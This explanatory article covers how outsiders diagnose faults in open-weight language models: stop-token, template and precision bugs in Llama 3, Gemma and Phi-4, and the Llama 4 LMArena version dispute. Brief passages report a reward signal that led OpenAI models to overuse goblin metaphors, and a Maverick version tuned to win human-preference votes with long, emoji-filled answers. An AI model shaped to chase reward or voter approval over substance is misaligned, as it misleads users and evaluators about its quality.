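# How outside researchers diagnose faults in open-weight language models without the developer's help

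## What a downloaded model contains and what stays with its developer

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters, the weights, anyone can download and run. The developer usually keeps the rest private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, notes that most models people call "open source" are really open-weight, because their developers release neither the training code nor the datasets, and gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. When such a model misbehaves, people outside the company can study only the published files and what the model does when they run it. Weights-only diagnosis is the attempt to find out from these alone what is wrong with a model and why. Hobbyists, academics and engineers at other companies do this work, often in public on discussion pages and bug trackers.

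Outside researchers meet problems like one from April 2024, when users of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a conversational model that Meta had just released, found that it did not stop writing. The user who opened the discussion *Update generation_config.json* on the model's download page reported that it finished a reply and then kept going. Another saw it write the user's next message too. On 19 April, AswanthCManoj (2024) proposed a repair in *eos token fix*.

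The complaint could have several different causes. Training may have left the weights without a reliable way to end an answer. The script that formats the conversation may mark the end of a turn with a signal that is missing from the other files, or a settings file may list the wrong stop signal. The program that runs the model may have a bug. Someone may also have damaged the model while compressing it. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which changes them slightly, and many home users run quantized copies made by third parties. In the thread *this model can not stop*, one reply pointed to outdated software, another reported that most older quantized copies kept generating text while recent ones stopped, and a third came from someone who could not reproduce the fault.

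Software bugs of this kind are common enough to take seriously. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 929 bugs from five inference engines (programs, such as llama.cpp and vLLM, that run models). In 102 of the bugs, the engine produced wrong text. Fifteen of those involved output of abnormal length, including output that never ended, and 13 involved repeated strings.

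### From a typed message to an answer

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are numbered units of text, often a word or part of a word. It appears to hold a conversation because of how the accompanying files arrange those tokens and how the developer trained the model to continue them.

The chat template is a script that ships with the model, either inside tokenizer_config.json or as a separate file. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts the download pages of most open-weight models, explains that the template turns the list of messages into a single text, with control tokens that mark where each speaker begins and ends. These markers differ between models, even between two models built on the same base, and using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. Duplicate markers also do harm, and they are easy to produce because some tokenizers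 add a start-of-text marker that the template has already inserted. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Investigators can also prefill an answer by writing its first words themselves and leaving the assistant's turn open, so that the model continues from there.

Next the tokenizer, whose vocabulary and rules are also part of the release, splits the text into tokens and looks up their numbers. The engine reads the architecture from config.json, loads the weights and runs the numbers through the layers of the network. What comes out at the last position is a vector $h$, the model's internal state. The output layer, a matrix that the files usually label lm_head, holds one vector $w_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. The product $w_i \cdot h$ is that token's score, and the engine converts the scores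 into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(w_i \cdot h / T)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot h / T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature. Raising it makes improbable tokens more likely to be chosen. As it approaches zero, the most probable token is always chosen, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding is useful in diagnosis because it removes chance from the result, so two people with the same files should get the same answer, though they sometimes don't. Liu and colleagues counted 17 bugs in which the output still varied between engines or optimizations after users had turned off all randomness.

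An investigator with the weights can read the probability of every possible next token, including those the engine did not choose. Under the definition in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), an open-weight release must include the complete weights and tokenizer, a full account of the architecture, and enough code to compute the full probability distribution for any input.

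The file generation_config.json contains the developer's recommended sampling settings. Hugging Face's reference page *Generation* lists these settings, which include the temperature, two cut-offs that exclude improbable tokens (top_k and top_p) and an optional repetition penalty. The engine picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation for the next one until it meets a stop condition.

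Forgather's *EOS Tokens and generate() Stopping Criteria*, the documentation of a toolkit for preparing models, explains how that condition works in Hugging Face's Transformers library. After each step, the program compares the newest token with a list of end tokens in generation_config.json and ends the answer if it finds a match. Two older files also contain an end token entry, and the entries in the three files can differ. The program uses the one in config.json only if generation_config.json is absent, and the one in tokenizer_config.json has no effect on stopping.

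Llama 3's template closes each turn with an end-of-turn token, number 128009, and the model produced that token at the end of its answers. But Meta's generation_config.json listed only the end-of-text token, number 128001, as a signal to stop, so the program running the model found no match and kept generating.

A fault in the weights could have looked the same to a user. Training software often fills short examples up to a common length with padding tokens and leaves those tokens out of the error it tries to reduce. A reply in the forum thread *How to set the Pad Token for meta-llama/Llama-3 Models* warns that if someone uses one token both for padding and for ending an answer, the end token is left out too, and the model never learns when to stop. Editing a settings file can't fix that. Printing the raw tokens shows which fault is present. If the end-of-turn token appears where the answer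 should finish, the fault is not in the weights.

Other engine faults are much harder to tell from faults in the weights. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 70 resolved bugs in vLLM and SGLang, another engine, that lowered output quality without producing an error message. It attributes 30.6% to the engine's own logic, 25.5% to how the engine implements or configures a particular model (including some chat-template mistakes), 24.5% to low-level computing routines and 19.4% to limited numerical precision. One such bug cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a standard benchmark by nearly 30%, and developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found it.

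In about half of the 70 cases, developers compared the faulty engine with another one, often a slower implementation that they trusted. The bug is where the two diverge. This method requires a correct version to compare against, and nobody has one for a faulty set of weights. Outsiders have to compare the model with related ones instead: its base model, an earlier release, or a model of another size from the same family.

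### How a fault gets into the weights

Training happens in stages, and a fault can enter at any of them. In pretraining, the developer trains the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents but doesn't reliably answer questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example conversations laid out in the chat template. The model can learn from these to close its turns with an end-of-turn token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives them scores (the reward signal), and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. If the procedure favours an irrelevant feature, the model will produce more of it.

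Faults as well as abilities can also pass from one model to another through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. A fault may therefore come from text that a different model wrote. For example, DeepSeek reports in the model card for V3 (the description that accompanies a download) that it distilled reasoning ability from its R1 series into V3.

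The finished weights do not record which training stage produced which behaviour. If the developer also publishes the base model, an investigator can check whether a fault was present before post-training. DeepSeek released both the base and chat models of V3.1 for download, and the model card gives some training details, such as the 630 billion tokens used in the phase that extended the model's context to 32,000 tokens. Comparing the two models takes some care, because a base model does not respond to questions as an assistant does, and a tendency learned in pretraining may not show until later training brings it out.

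### What the developer keeps

Developer-side evidence is everything from a model's development that normally stays inside the company: the training data and the filters applied to it, the training code and its settings, the reward signals, the logs, the intermediate versions saved during training, and what the people who did the work remember. Technical reports disclose some of this. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the official documentation of 41 releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 criteria on average. Twenty-three stated the size of the training corpus, but none gave an adequate breakdown of its content by domain, disclosed enough for outsiders to replicate the data, or gave access to the training code. DeepSeek's first three releases in the study met six criteria each, and its most recent, V4-Flash,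 met three.

These counts measure what companies document, in a selected sample. The audit excludes post-training, so it doesn't cover reward signals or example conversations. The overall pattern is still clear enough, and *Instella* (2025), the report on a fully open model, likewise lists pretraining datasets, training pipelines and optimization settings among the things most open-weight developers withhold.

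A minority of developers publish nearly everything. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) released the weights, the training and evaluation code, and a list identifying every dataset and the version used. All the datasets are public. In Islam and Zaman's audit, the 14 releases of this more open type met 16.07 criteria on average. Part of the gap between them and the less open releases results from the grouping itself, because Islam and Zaman sorted releases by access to code and data. Even so, only three of the 14 documented the composition of their corpus by domain. Researchers can analyse the data for the others themselves, though this takes more work than reading a description.

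OpenAI used its own records to find out why its models had begun to mention goblins and other creatures at odd moments, and published the investigation as *Where the goblins came from*. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that one optional personality, called "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. This led OpenAI to a reward signal in the personality's training that accidentally favoured creature metaphors. A feedback loop in training had spread the habit to the other modes. Outside researchers with the weights could have counted goblin mentions in the models' output, but they would not have had the reward signal itself or the figures for each personality across all of ChatGPT's traffic.

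### Five questions for each case

Some investigations of this kind get much further than others, and people often call a fault "explained" when they mean only that it has gone away. Five questions distinguish the stages an investigation can reach.

1. Can other people reproduce the fault? A report gains weight when strangers get the same result from the same files, preferably with greedy decoding and in more than one engine.
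2. Where is it located? Locating a fault means showing which part produces it: the files around the model, the software that runs it, or the weights.
3. What in training caused it? The training cause is the data, objective or step that put the fault into the weights.
4. Can outsiders repair it, and does the rest of the model's behaviour survive the repair?
5. Has anyone confirmed the explanation, either the developer from its own records or an independent experimenter?

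Most of the work on Llama 3's endless answers went quickly. Several users reproduced the fault and traced it to the list of end tokens. They repaired it by adding one number to that list, which required no retraining because training never reads the setting. One user tested the edited file with greedy decoding and got a haiku that ended where it should. The repair did not work for everyone. Another user's model then produced an endless series of end-of-turn markers and empty assistant turns, and people who ran the model in one popular chat program had to change a display option and, in at least one case, enter the stop signal by hand. The advice in GGreedy's *Endless genreration* was to change a number in config.json instead. In *Fix eos_token in tokenizer_config.json*, hypocoristique later pointed out that Meta had added the fix to its own repository, which is about as good a confirmation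 of the fault's location and the repair as outsiders can get.

The users cited here could not say why Meta had trained Llama 3 to end its turns with a different token from the one that ends a text. A commenter in *Update needed to stop infinite generation* wrote that the model does so "for whatever reason" and listed workarounds. In *Why does tokenizer.apply_chat_template() add multiple eos tokens?*, a user guessed that Meta wanted to avoid overwriting what the model had learned about the end-of-text token in pretraining. That is plausible, but it is equally possible that Meta was following a convention, and the explanation can't be determined from the downloaded files.

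This gap did little harm here because the fault was in a settings file. The same fault appeared elsewhere. Alibaba released the 9-billion-parameter version of its Qwen3.5 model without any list of end tokens for conversation, though a larger version had one. friday-and-co's *Qwen3.5-9B (+ generation_config.json)* is a copy of the smaller model with one added file, which stopped the runaway text without changing the weights. When the fault is in the weights, not knowing the training cause does more harm, because the cause would help researchers predict where else the fault will appear and whether the next version will have it.

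Together, such cases form a natural experiment, in which circumstances create the conditions that a researcher would otherwise have to arrange. Many capable people investigated models they had not built, with full access to the weights and almost no access to the training records. Their progress is evidence of how much researchers can learn from a model's weights and behaviour.

This is an imperfect experiment because outsiders and developers are not fully separated. Meta's model card already contained a workaround for the stopping problem when users began to discuss it. In *Gemma models break mid-chat*, a thread on Google's developer forum, someone answered a complaint by saying that "we" had reduced the model's "laziness" and mentioned a new chat template. Attention is also very uneven. The page where AswanthCManoj posted a repair had 210 community threads, while a fault in a model with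 a few hundred users may never be examined closely. No one keeps a register of abandoned investigations, so the documented cases probably lean towards faults that were striking or that someone solved.

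## Tokenizer, chat-template and numerical errors in Gemma, Llama 3 and Phi-4

Daniel and Michael Han are brothers who run Unsloth, a tool for fine-tuning, which here means training a downloaded model further on one's own examples. People who fine-tune models watch a number that ordinary users never see, the loss. It measures how badly the model predicts a text of $n$ tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

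The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each token that comes next. After Google released its Gemma models in early 2024, the brothers saw loss values that did not fit a model of that quality. A high loss at the start of fine-tuning, before the new training has changed anything, suggests that the program's calculation differs from the one the developer used to train the weights. On 6 March 2024 the brothers published *Fixing All Gemma Bugs*, a list of eight errors.

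### The Gemma list

The brothers' most important warning was about leaving out the beginning-of-text token that should start Gemma's input. Without it, the loss starts very high. They also tried a knock-knock joke in several formats. With the token, and a line break after the marker that opens the model's turn, Gemma correctly answered "Gemma who?" Without the token, it answered "Knock knock." With the token but no line break, it answered that a complete response would follow. Google's technical report printed a format with an extra word, "model", after the end-of-turn marker, and that format produced "Gemma what?" The brothers concluded that the extra word was a typo. One joke is weak evidence for this, though Google later accepted their list.

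The other six errors concerned arithmetic. Gemma's code existed in several programming frameworks, and the versions did not all do the same calculation. One difference was the activation function, a curve that each layer applies to every number in its middle stage. Nearly all versions outside JAX, a framework from Google, used the exact form of a curve named GELU, while the JAX versions used an approximation. The reference page *torch.nn.functional.gelu* in PyTorch's documentation gives both formulas, in which $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$:

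$$\text{exact: } x\,\Phi(x) \qquad \text{approximate: } \tfrac{1}{2}x\left(1+\tanh\left(\sqrt{2/\pi}\,(x+0.044715\,x^3)\right)\right)$$

The exact and approximate GELU curves almost coincide. For an input of 1, TensorFlow's *tf.keras.activations.gelu* lists 0.84134 for the exact form and 0.84119 for the approximation, a difference of about 0.02%. But the default Gemma configuration in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* applies the function to 24,576 values in each of 28 layers, or nearly 690,000 times for every token. A reply to risaxD19 in *Update config.json* confirms that the developers trained Gemma with the approximation. The approximation is the correct choice because training fitted the weights to it.

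Gemma multiplies each token vector by the square root of the number of entries in it, which for the larger model is $\sqrt{3072} = 55.4256$. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only seven binary digits after the leading one, so between 32 and 64 it can store only multiples of 0.25. The factor is rounded to 55.5, which is 0.13% too large. In the smaller model, $\sqrt{2048} = 45.2548$ becomes 45.25, an error of only 0.01%. Google's own code converts the factor to the model's working format, so it does this rounding whenever it runs in bfloat16. A version that keeps the more accurate 55.4256 will give slightly different results.

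In other places, the rounding itself was the mistake. Each layer rescales its input by a factor that Gemma stores as a difference from 1. Just above 1, bfloat16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so a stored difference of 0.003 is lost when the program adds 1 in that format. The brothers recommended doing this step in 32 bits and rounding only at the end.

The rounding of token positions caused a worse error. Gemma encodes a token's place in the text by rotating parts of its internal vectors through angles proportional to the position number. The Keras version stored these numbers in bfloat16, which can represent only multiples of 32 just below 8,192. Positions 8,190 and 8,191 were both rounded to 8,192, so near the end of a long text the model could no longer distinguish neighbouring tokens by position. The brothers found essentially the same fault in Hugging Face's Transformers library, and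 version 4.38.2 fixed it. They also found that dividing by a number gave more accurate angles than multiplying by its reciprocal, which involves an extra rounding.

Daniel Han had found the errors by comparing five implementations. In a Reddit post that a user copied into the Hugging Face thread *Dont download, google scuttled this model*, he reported that the changes together cut the numerical error from about 10,000 to about 100, mainly on long texts. This error measures how closely programs agree, not whether Gemma's answers improved. A Gemma team member who signed as Surya praised the work in the same thread and said that Google was pushing fixes for all the issues. Surya added that the inconsistencies mostly hurt fine-tuning and that most did not affect people who only ran Google's own fine-tuned models.

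Other outsiders had also noticed part of this. Ecosyste.ms' *google/gemma_pytorch issues and pull requests*, a list of reports and proposed changes to Google's PyTorch code, shows that aboros98 reported an inconsistency with the JAX version and thebraingen proposed two changes to remove it before Han submitted his change to the activation function. Han later proposed a change to rounding, and michaelmoynihan, who had also opened the change that added Gemma 2, then proposed a similar one.

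### Beginning tokens, untrained tokens and padding in Llama 3

In his talk *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama, & Phi 3*, Daniel Han also counted eight bugs in Llama 3. Several of them are problems that people can run into when fine-tuning the model, even if Meta's files are correct.

The first error is a duplicated beginning-of-sequence token. If someone fine-tunes a model on examples with two of these tokens and later runs it with one, every prompt differs from the fine-tuning examples, and accuracy drops. The llama.cpp engine now warns users about the duplicate, after a community contribution.

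The second trap concerns tokens whose vectors Meta never trained in the base model. They include the reserved special tokens, the end-of-turn token and the two markers that enclose the speaker's name. The conversational version has working vectors for the turn markers, because post-training uses them. Han plotted the average value of the token vectors, and for some of these tokens it was zero. Anyone who fine-tunes the base model with the conversational template depends on these vectors, and the calculation of weight updates can then fail and return "not a number". Han's repair is to replace each untrained vector with the mean of the trained ones:

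$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

The set $S$ must contain only trained tokens. Vectors of zero add nothing to the sum but raise the count, so including them would make the result too small. Training the input vectors and the output layer along with the rest of the model also solves the problem. Han said that the Llama team had set some of the vectors to zero on purpose because the model does not use them. Anyone can check the zeros in the downloaded file, but the purpose is his interpretation. (In MiniMax M2, a later case, tokens lost their function in post-training instead.)

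The third is the padding error, which makes a model write without end because one token serves both for padding and for ending an answer. In the loss, each token has a weight $m_t$, which is 0 for padding and 1 for everything else:

$$L = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_{t} m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Suppose a training example ends with "Paris." and an end token, followed by three padding tokens. If the end token and the padding token are the same, all four get a weight of zero, including the one that should have taught the model to stop. Han noted that Phi-3, a Microsoft model, used the same token for both. Unsloth's software checks for this and chooses an unused token for padding, or adds a new one if the vocabulary has none.

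### The repair of Phi-4

Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, was released with the padding error in its settings. Its tokenizer used the end-of-text token to begin a text, to end it and to pad it. In *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes*, published on 10 January 2025, the Han brothers argued that the end token should be the end-of-turn token, because otherwise answers finished with both markers in a row. They replaced the padding token with one of the vocabulary's unused "dummy" tokens. They also reported that the chat template always opened a new assistant turn at the end of a conversation, even when the calling program had disabled this.

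Han described on Reddit how he found these faults. After users complained of strange output, he ran the original model and saw the extra end token. He also noticed the extra assistant opening, which appeared even though he had switched off the setting that requests it, and traced it to a line in tokenizer_config.json. He says that as soon as he read the code, he knew fine-tuning would go wrong, because he had seen the padding mistake in other models. The blogger Simon Willison had seen the stray end-of-turn marker in his own experiments, and in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* he credited the brothers with explaining it.

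The template fault matters when the serving program also opens the assistant's turn, because the model then receives two openings. In the lines below, OPEN, NAME-END and CLOSE stand for the special tokens that start a turn, end the speaker's name and close the turn.

- Wrong: `OPEN user NAME-END What is the capital of France? CLOSE OPEN assistant NAME-END OPEN assistant NAME-END`
- Corrected: `OPEN user NAME-END What is the capital of France? CLOSE OPEN assistant NAME-END`

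Unsloth had a commercial reason to advertise such finds, since it was preparing a paid version of its software. Its first evidence that the fixes helped was weak. It cited Reddit users, one of whom had run a private multiple-choice test and another who had asked the model to draw a house in text characters. It also cited Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, where the corrected model scored as well as or better than Microsoft's upload.

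The leaderboard scores were more mixed. In a Hacker News discussion from January 2025, a commenter reported that the Microsoft and Unsloth uploads of Phi-4 scored higher than an early copy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and on BBH, a set of mixed reasoning tasks. They scored much lower on MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MUSR (reasoning about long stories). Han said he was "dumbfounded" too. He pointed out that Microsoft's upload, which did not yet include his fixes, also did worse on MATH, so the fixes could not be the reason. By the same reasoning, the fixes do not explain the higher IFEval and BBH scores if Microsoft's upload had those too. Han's first guess was that the leaderboard had tested the early copy without any chat template, which would help on MATH and hurt on IFEval.

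Microsoft had reported a MATH score of 80.4 for Phi-4, but another commenter noted that the leaderboard gave both the original and the corrected model a little over 12. Han replied that his fixes had raised the score to 20%, and he suspected that the leaderboard rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. Even his figure was 60 points below Microsoft's, so the leaderboard was a poor way to judge a small change in the settings. Unsloth also reported that its 4-bit version outscored Microsoft's full 16-bit upload. Compression doesn't normally add ability, so formatting, test settings or chance must account for at least part of the difference. After a reader mocked the evidence, Han agreed that it was "not super convincing".

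Microsoft's review is better evidence that the diagnosis was right. An employee with the username gugarosa opened *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai* on the model's page, thanked Han for the blog post and said that Microsoft was running extra tests to check that the model lost no capability. Microsoft explained that the dummy tokens existed only to bring the vocabulary up to a multiple of 64, for speed, and that neither pretraining nor fine-tuning had used them. A user asked whether changing the end token could make the model stop too early or ramble. The employee answered that, as far as he knew, Microsoft had fine-tuned the model with the end-of-turn token, but that pretraining had involved the end-of-text token, which could cause such problems. Microsoft then merged the changes. The model's *special_tokens_map.json* now lists the end-of-turn token as the end token and a dummy token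 as the padding token.

The accepted repair introduced a new fault. The original *generation_config.json* listed two tokens at which programs should stop, end-of-text (100257) and end-of-turn (100265), but the edited file listed only 100265. Soon afterwards, ben-ubi reported in *Intermittent nonsensical output* that the updated model had correctly named the capital of France, then opened a new user turn and written a garbled physics exercise in Hindi. ben-ubi could not reproduce this with the earlier files, and found that listing both end tokens seemed to fix it.

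The Microsoft employee later opened a proposal to restore the second token, and Microsoft explained the fault using a measurement that open weights make possible. After the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." the model gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.72 and the end-of-turn token 0.27. Greedy decoding therefore always picks the end-of-text token, which is missing from the list of stop tokens, so generation continues. Random sampling at a temperature of 1 would pick the listed token about a quarter of the time, which would explain why ben-ubi saw the fault only some of the time. Microsoft got the same result in two versions of Transformers and two of vLLM, and generation stopped correctly once the list contained both tokens.

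It is not certain who shortened the list. The Hans had called the end-of-text token wrong, but a copy of the model tagged "unsloth", whose settings tjsw uploaded in *generation_config.json*, has the new padding token and still lists both end tokens. This suggests that the omission may have come with Microsoft's edit. Microsoft had resisted a similar change before. When a user proposed a different end token for Phi-3, the Microsoft employee declined on Hugging Face and pointed people to *generation_config.json*, which one commenter said listed three. Another insisted that the end-of-text token mattered only for training the base model. The measured probabilities show that this is false for Phi-4. Microsoft's recollection of its own fine-tuning may be correct, but it did not predict how the model would end a short answer. Nobody in these discussions explains why the weights favour the end-of-text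 token there. Forgather's documentation recommends listing both tokens when adding a conversational format to a base model, which avoids the problem whatever its cause.

Copies of Phi-4 had to be corrected separately. In *Unsloth Tokenizer Bug Fizes*, a user asked the maker of a modified version to adopt the corrections that Microsoft had accepted, and the maker did so without having tested the result. In *Update*, eleius asked the same of someone who distributed a compressed copy. The distributor replied that it already had every correction except the one to the padding token, which matters only in training.

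### What the investigators had to compare with

In each case the investigators had something to compare the faulty part with, so they didn't have to work out the right behaviour from the weights alone. For Gemma, they had the JAX code and a technical report. For Llama 3, Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* set out the conversation format and warned that users had to reproduce it exactly. The conversational model served as a comparison for the base model's untrained tokens. A user in omarkilani's *Please add <end-of-turn> as a stop token to the HF config* stopped the endless answers by using the tokenizer from the 70-billion-parameter version. For Phi-4, ben-ubi compared the settings with an earlier version of them.

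A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but not which side is wrong. Gemma's report, for example, contained a typo. Phi-4's report printed the same template that Han considered faulty, so comparing the template with the report would have revealed no mismatch. Han inferred that Microsoft had used that format in training, and objected to it because most serving software is designed to open the assistant's turn itself. For Gemma, the correct activation function depended on which curve the developers had used in training.

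The investigators learned less about how the errors had arisen. When a Hacker News reader asked how Microsoft's official files could contain bugs, Han could only suggest that someone in a large team might have overlooked a small mistake. Surya gave a better clue for Gemma, saying that Google had done all its internal development on its own chips, known as TPUs, and had no example of large-scale PyTorch training on Nvidia hardware to offer. The developers could easily have missed errors in versions they rarely used.

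### Template and tokenizer corrections in 2026

Releases in 2026 still needed this kind of correction. Chat templates had become more complicated, because they also had to format a model's written reasoning and its tool calls, which are requests for an outside program to search, run code or edit a file.

Volunteers still made some of the corrections for Google's Gemma 4. In *vocab*, pwilkin (2026) fixed an edge case in llama.cpp's tokenizer and added tests, under the label "Yet Another Tokenizer Fix". The project's maintainer approved the change on 9 April. Google made other corrections itself. According to The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs*, it fixed tool calling and reduced the number of truncated answers. The 31-billion-parameter model's score rose by 10.1 points to 62.7% on a test of telecom customer service, but by only 0.4 points to 74.2% on a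 general test of tool calling. Users complained that Google had kept the name "Gemma 4", which makes it hard to know which version someone has tested. Unsloth was now passing on Google's corrections. danielhanchen (2026) added the official template update to Unsloth's files on 18 July, and localguy's *Critical Unsloth Gemma-4 Chat Template Updates for Tool Calling* also credits Google with the new templates in Unsloth's copies.

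Volunteers maintain an unofficial chat template for Alibaba's Qwen models. scchow's copy of *Fixed jinja chat templates for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 & 3.8* credits the corrections to Frédéric Guigand and much of the test suite to Juan Calderon-Perez. Version 22.3 dates from 20 August 2026. Guigand reports that the official Qwen 3.8 template stops with an error if a user switches reasoning off, crashes when a program sends a tool's arguments as a string, and inserts blank reasoning blocks into the conversation history. Anyone can check these faults by running the template. Other changes are closer to preferences. The official template defaults to the highest level of reasoning, which Guigand considers wasteful because the model can use up its allowance before it answers, so he chose a medium level. He also claims that blanking out past reasoning, as was done earlier, made the model abandon more than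 80% of its turns too early, but the page gives no experiment to support the figure. The suite's 101 tests check the text that the template produces, not whether Qwen gives better answers with it.

People who correct Gemma 4 also disagree about how to handle past reasoning. The official template keeps the model's reasoning between tool calls while it works on one request, then drops it when the user sends another message. An automated audit posted as *Chat template may re-inject prior-turn reasoning during multi-turn tool use* objects to keeping reasoning between tool calls, arguing that the model rereads its accumulated thoughts and may begin to repeat itself. On one modified version of Gemma 4, four of 12 runs looped with the official template and none did with a template that removed the reasoning. If the second group also had 12 runs and the template made no difference, all four loops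 would fall in the official group about 5% of the time. The result is suggestive, but the audit did not measure loops on Google's own models, and some reasoning models loop even when their files are correct.

dimondev's *fix* proposes the opposite, keeping the reasoning from tool calls after the user's next message. According to a version filed for the smallest model, the current template deletes that reasoning at that point, so the engine has to recompute about 27% of the text it had already processed and stored. digifella's *Gemma 4 Chat Template Fix* (2026) reports that Google added an option to preserve reasoning across turns, and attributes failures in long tasks to the earlier behaviour. The vLLM project recommends another template, but a user who posted *What is the correct chat template when serving gemma4?* on its forum found that this template omitted reasoning during tool calls.

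The activation-function dispute could be settled because someone knew how the developers had trained Gemma. Settling the template dispute the same way would require knowing how Google arranged past reasoning in Gemma 4's training conversations, which neither proposal cites. Outsiders could still run the competing templates on the same long tasks and count the failures. This would show which one works better, but it wouldn't establish which one Google used in training.

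## Llama 4 and the gap between the advertised and the released model

Meta released two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025: Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, and Scout, with 109 billion. It advertised a Maverick score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher score. Many people who then tried the models got disappointing results. Software bugs like those in Gemma caused some of the trouble, but the advertised score also came from a version of Maverick that Meta had not released.

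### The experimental version on LMArena

LMArena converts votes into ratings. If model A has the rating $R_A$ and model B has $R_B$, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them. The rating measures which answers visitors like, and they may like a long, friendly answer more than a correct one.

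In its announcement, Meta attributed the LMArena score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. This was easy to overlook, and Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, first wrote that Maverick itself was in second place, then added a correction. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the LMArena entry was named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and LMArena did not expressly forbid customized versions. But Meta had not pointed out that the score did not apply to the downloadable model.

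Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the downloadable version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that users had seen on the leaderboard. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that testers also found Maverick did worse on other platforms than on LMArena, even when they used Meta's recommended system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message). Using that prompt was a useful check because a different one can change a model's style without any change to the weights.

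LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, with the prompts, answers and votes. The answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often contained emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its policies and added the downloadable version to the site.

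By 12 April the released Maverick was in 32nd place. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025) lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models above it, most of them months old. The ranking exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models had nearly the same score. The Decoder pointed out that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

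LMArena also offers a ranking with "style control", which is meant to remove the effect of length and formatting from the votes. The experimental version fell from second to fifth in that ranking, so length and formatting account for some of its popularity but apparently not all of it. Style control may not correct for other things voters like, such as a warm tone. Outsiders did not have the experimental model's weights, so they could not investigate further by examining it.

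Meta did not dispute that the versions differed. A spokesperson called the LMArena entry a chat-optimized version that Meta had experimented with. In a podcast interview that Willison (2025) excerpted on 1 May, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that his team had found it relatively easy to tune a Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released model had no such tuning. He presented this as a reason to distrust the leaderboard, but it also confirmed what outsiders had inferred from the announcement and the answers.

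*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 models that Meta had tested privately on LMArena's main leaderboard before release, and another 16 on its leaderboard for models that read images. If a company tests 27 equally good versions and publishes only the best score, luck alone should put that score about two standard errors above the true value. LMArena, which now calls itself Arena, replied in *Our response* that the effect is small, around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes arrive. Eleven points would raise the chance of winning a vote from 50% to 51.6%. This dispute is about lucky scores for a model that the company then releases, whereas Meta published the score of one version of Maverick and released another. Arena also wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models, but the experimental Maverick was not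 publicly available.

### Wrong model, faulty hosting or weaker weights

The use of a different model explains why the released Maverick fell short of its LMArena score, but not why Scout sometimes produced gibberish or why both models did badly on long texts. Those problems might have arisen because hosting companies ran the released models incorrectly, or because the weights were weaker than Meta claimed.

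In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that the substitution had gone beyond LMArena. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as telling the Financial Times that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". Outsiders could not have established this from the downloaded files, which don't record the version behind each published score. LeCun's testimony has limits because he was on bad terms with the company's new AI leadership and, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, had recently said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. His remarks support the suspicion that Meta chose versions to suit the tests, but the published quotations don't identify the benchmarks, so they don't show which other scores are unreliable.

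Outsiders were able to check Meta's scores on two benchmarks. The developers of vLLM ran the downloadable Maverick on MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts. Meta had reported 80.5 on MMLU Pro and 90 on ChartQA. On three types of hardware, vLLM's developers got between 80.2 and 80.4 on MMLU Pro and between 89.3 and 89.4 on ChartQA. The released weights can therefore produce both scores almost exactly, so there is no need to suppose that Meta used another model for them.

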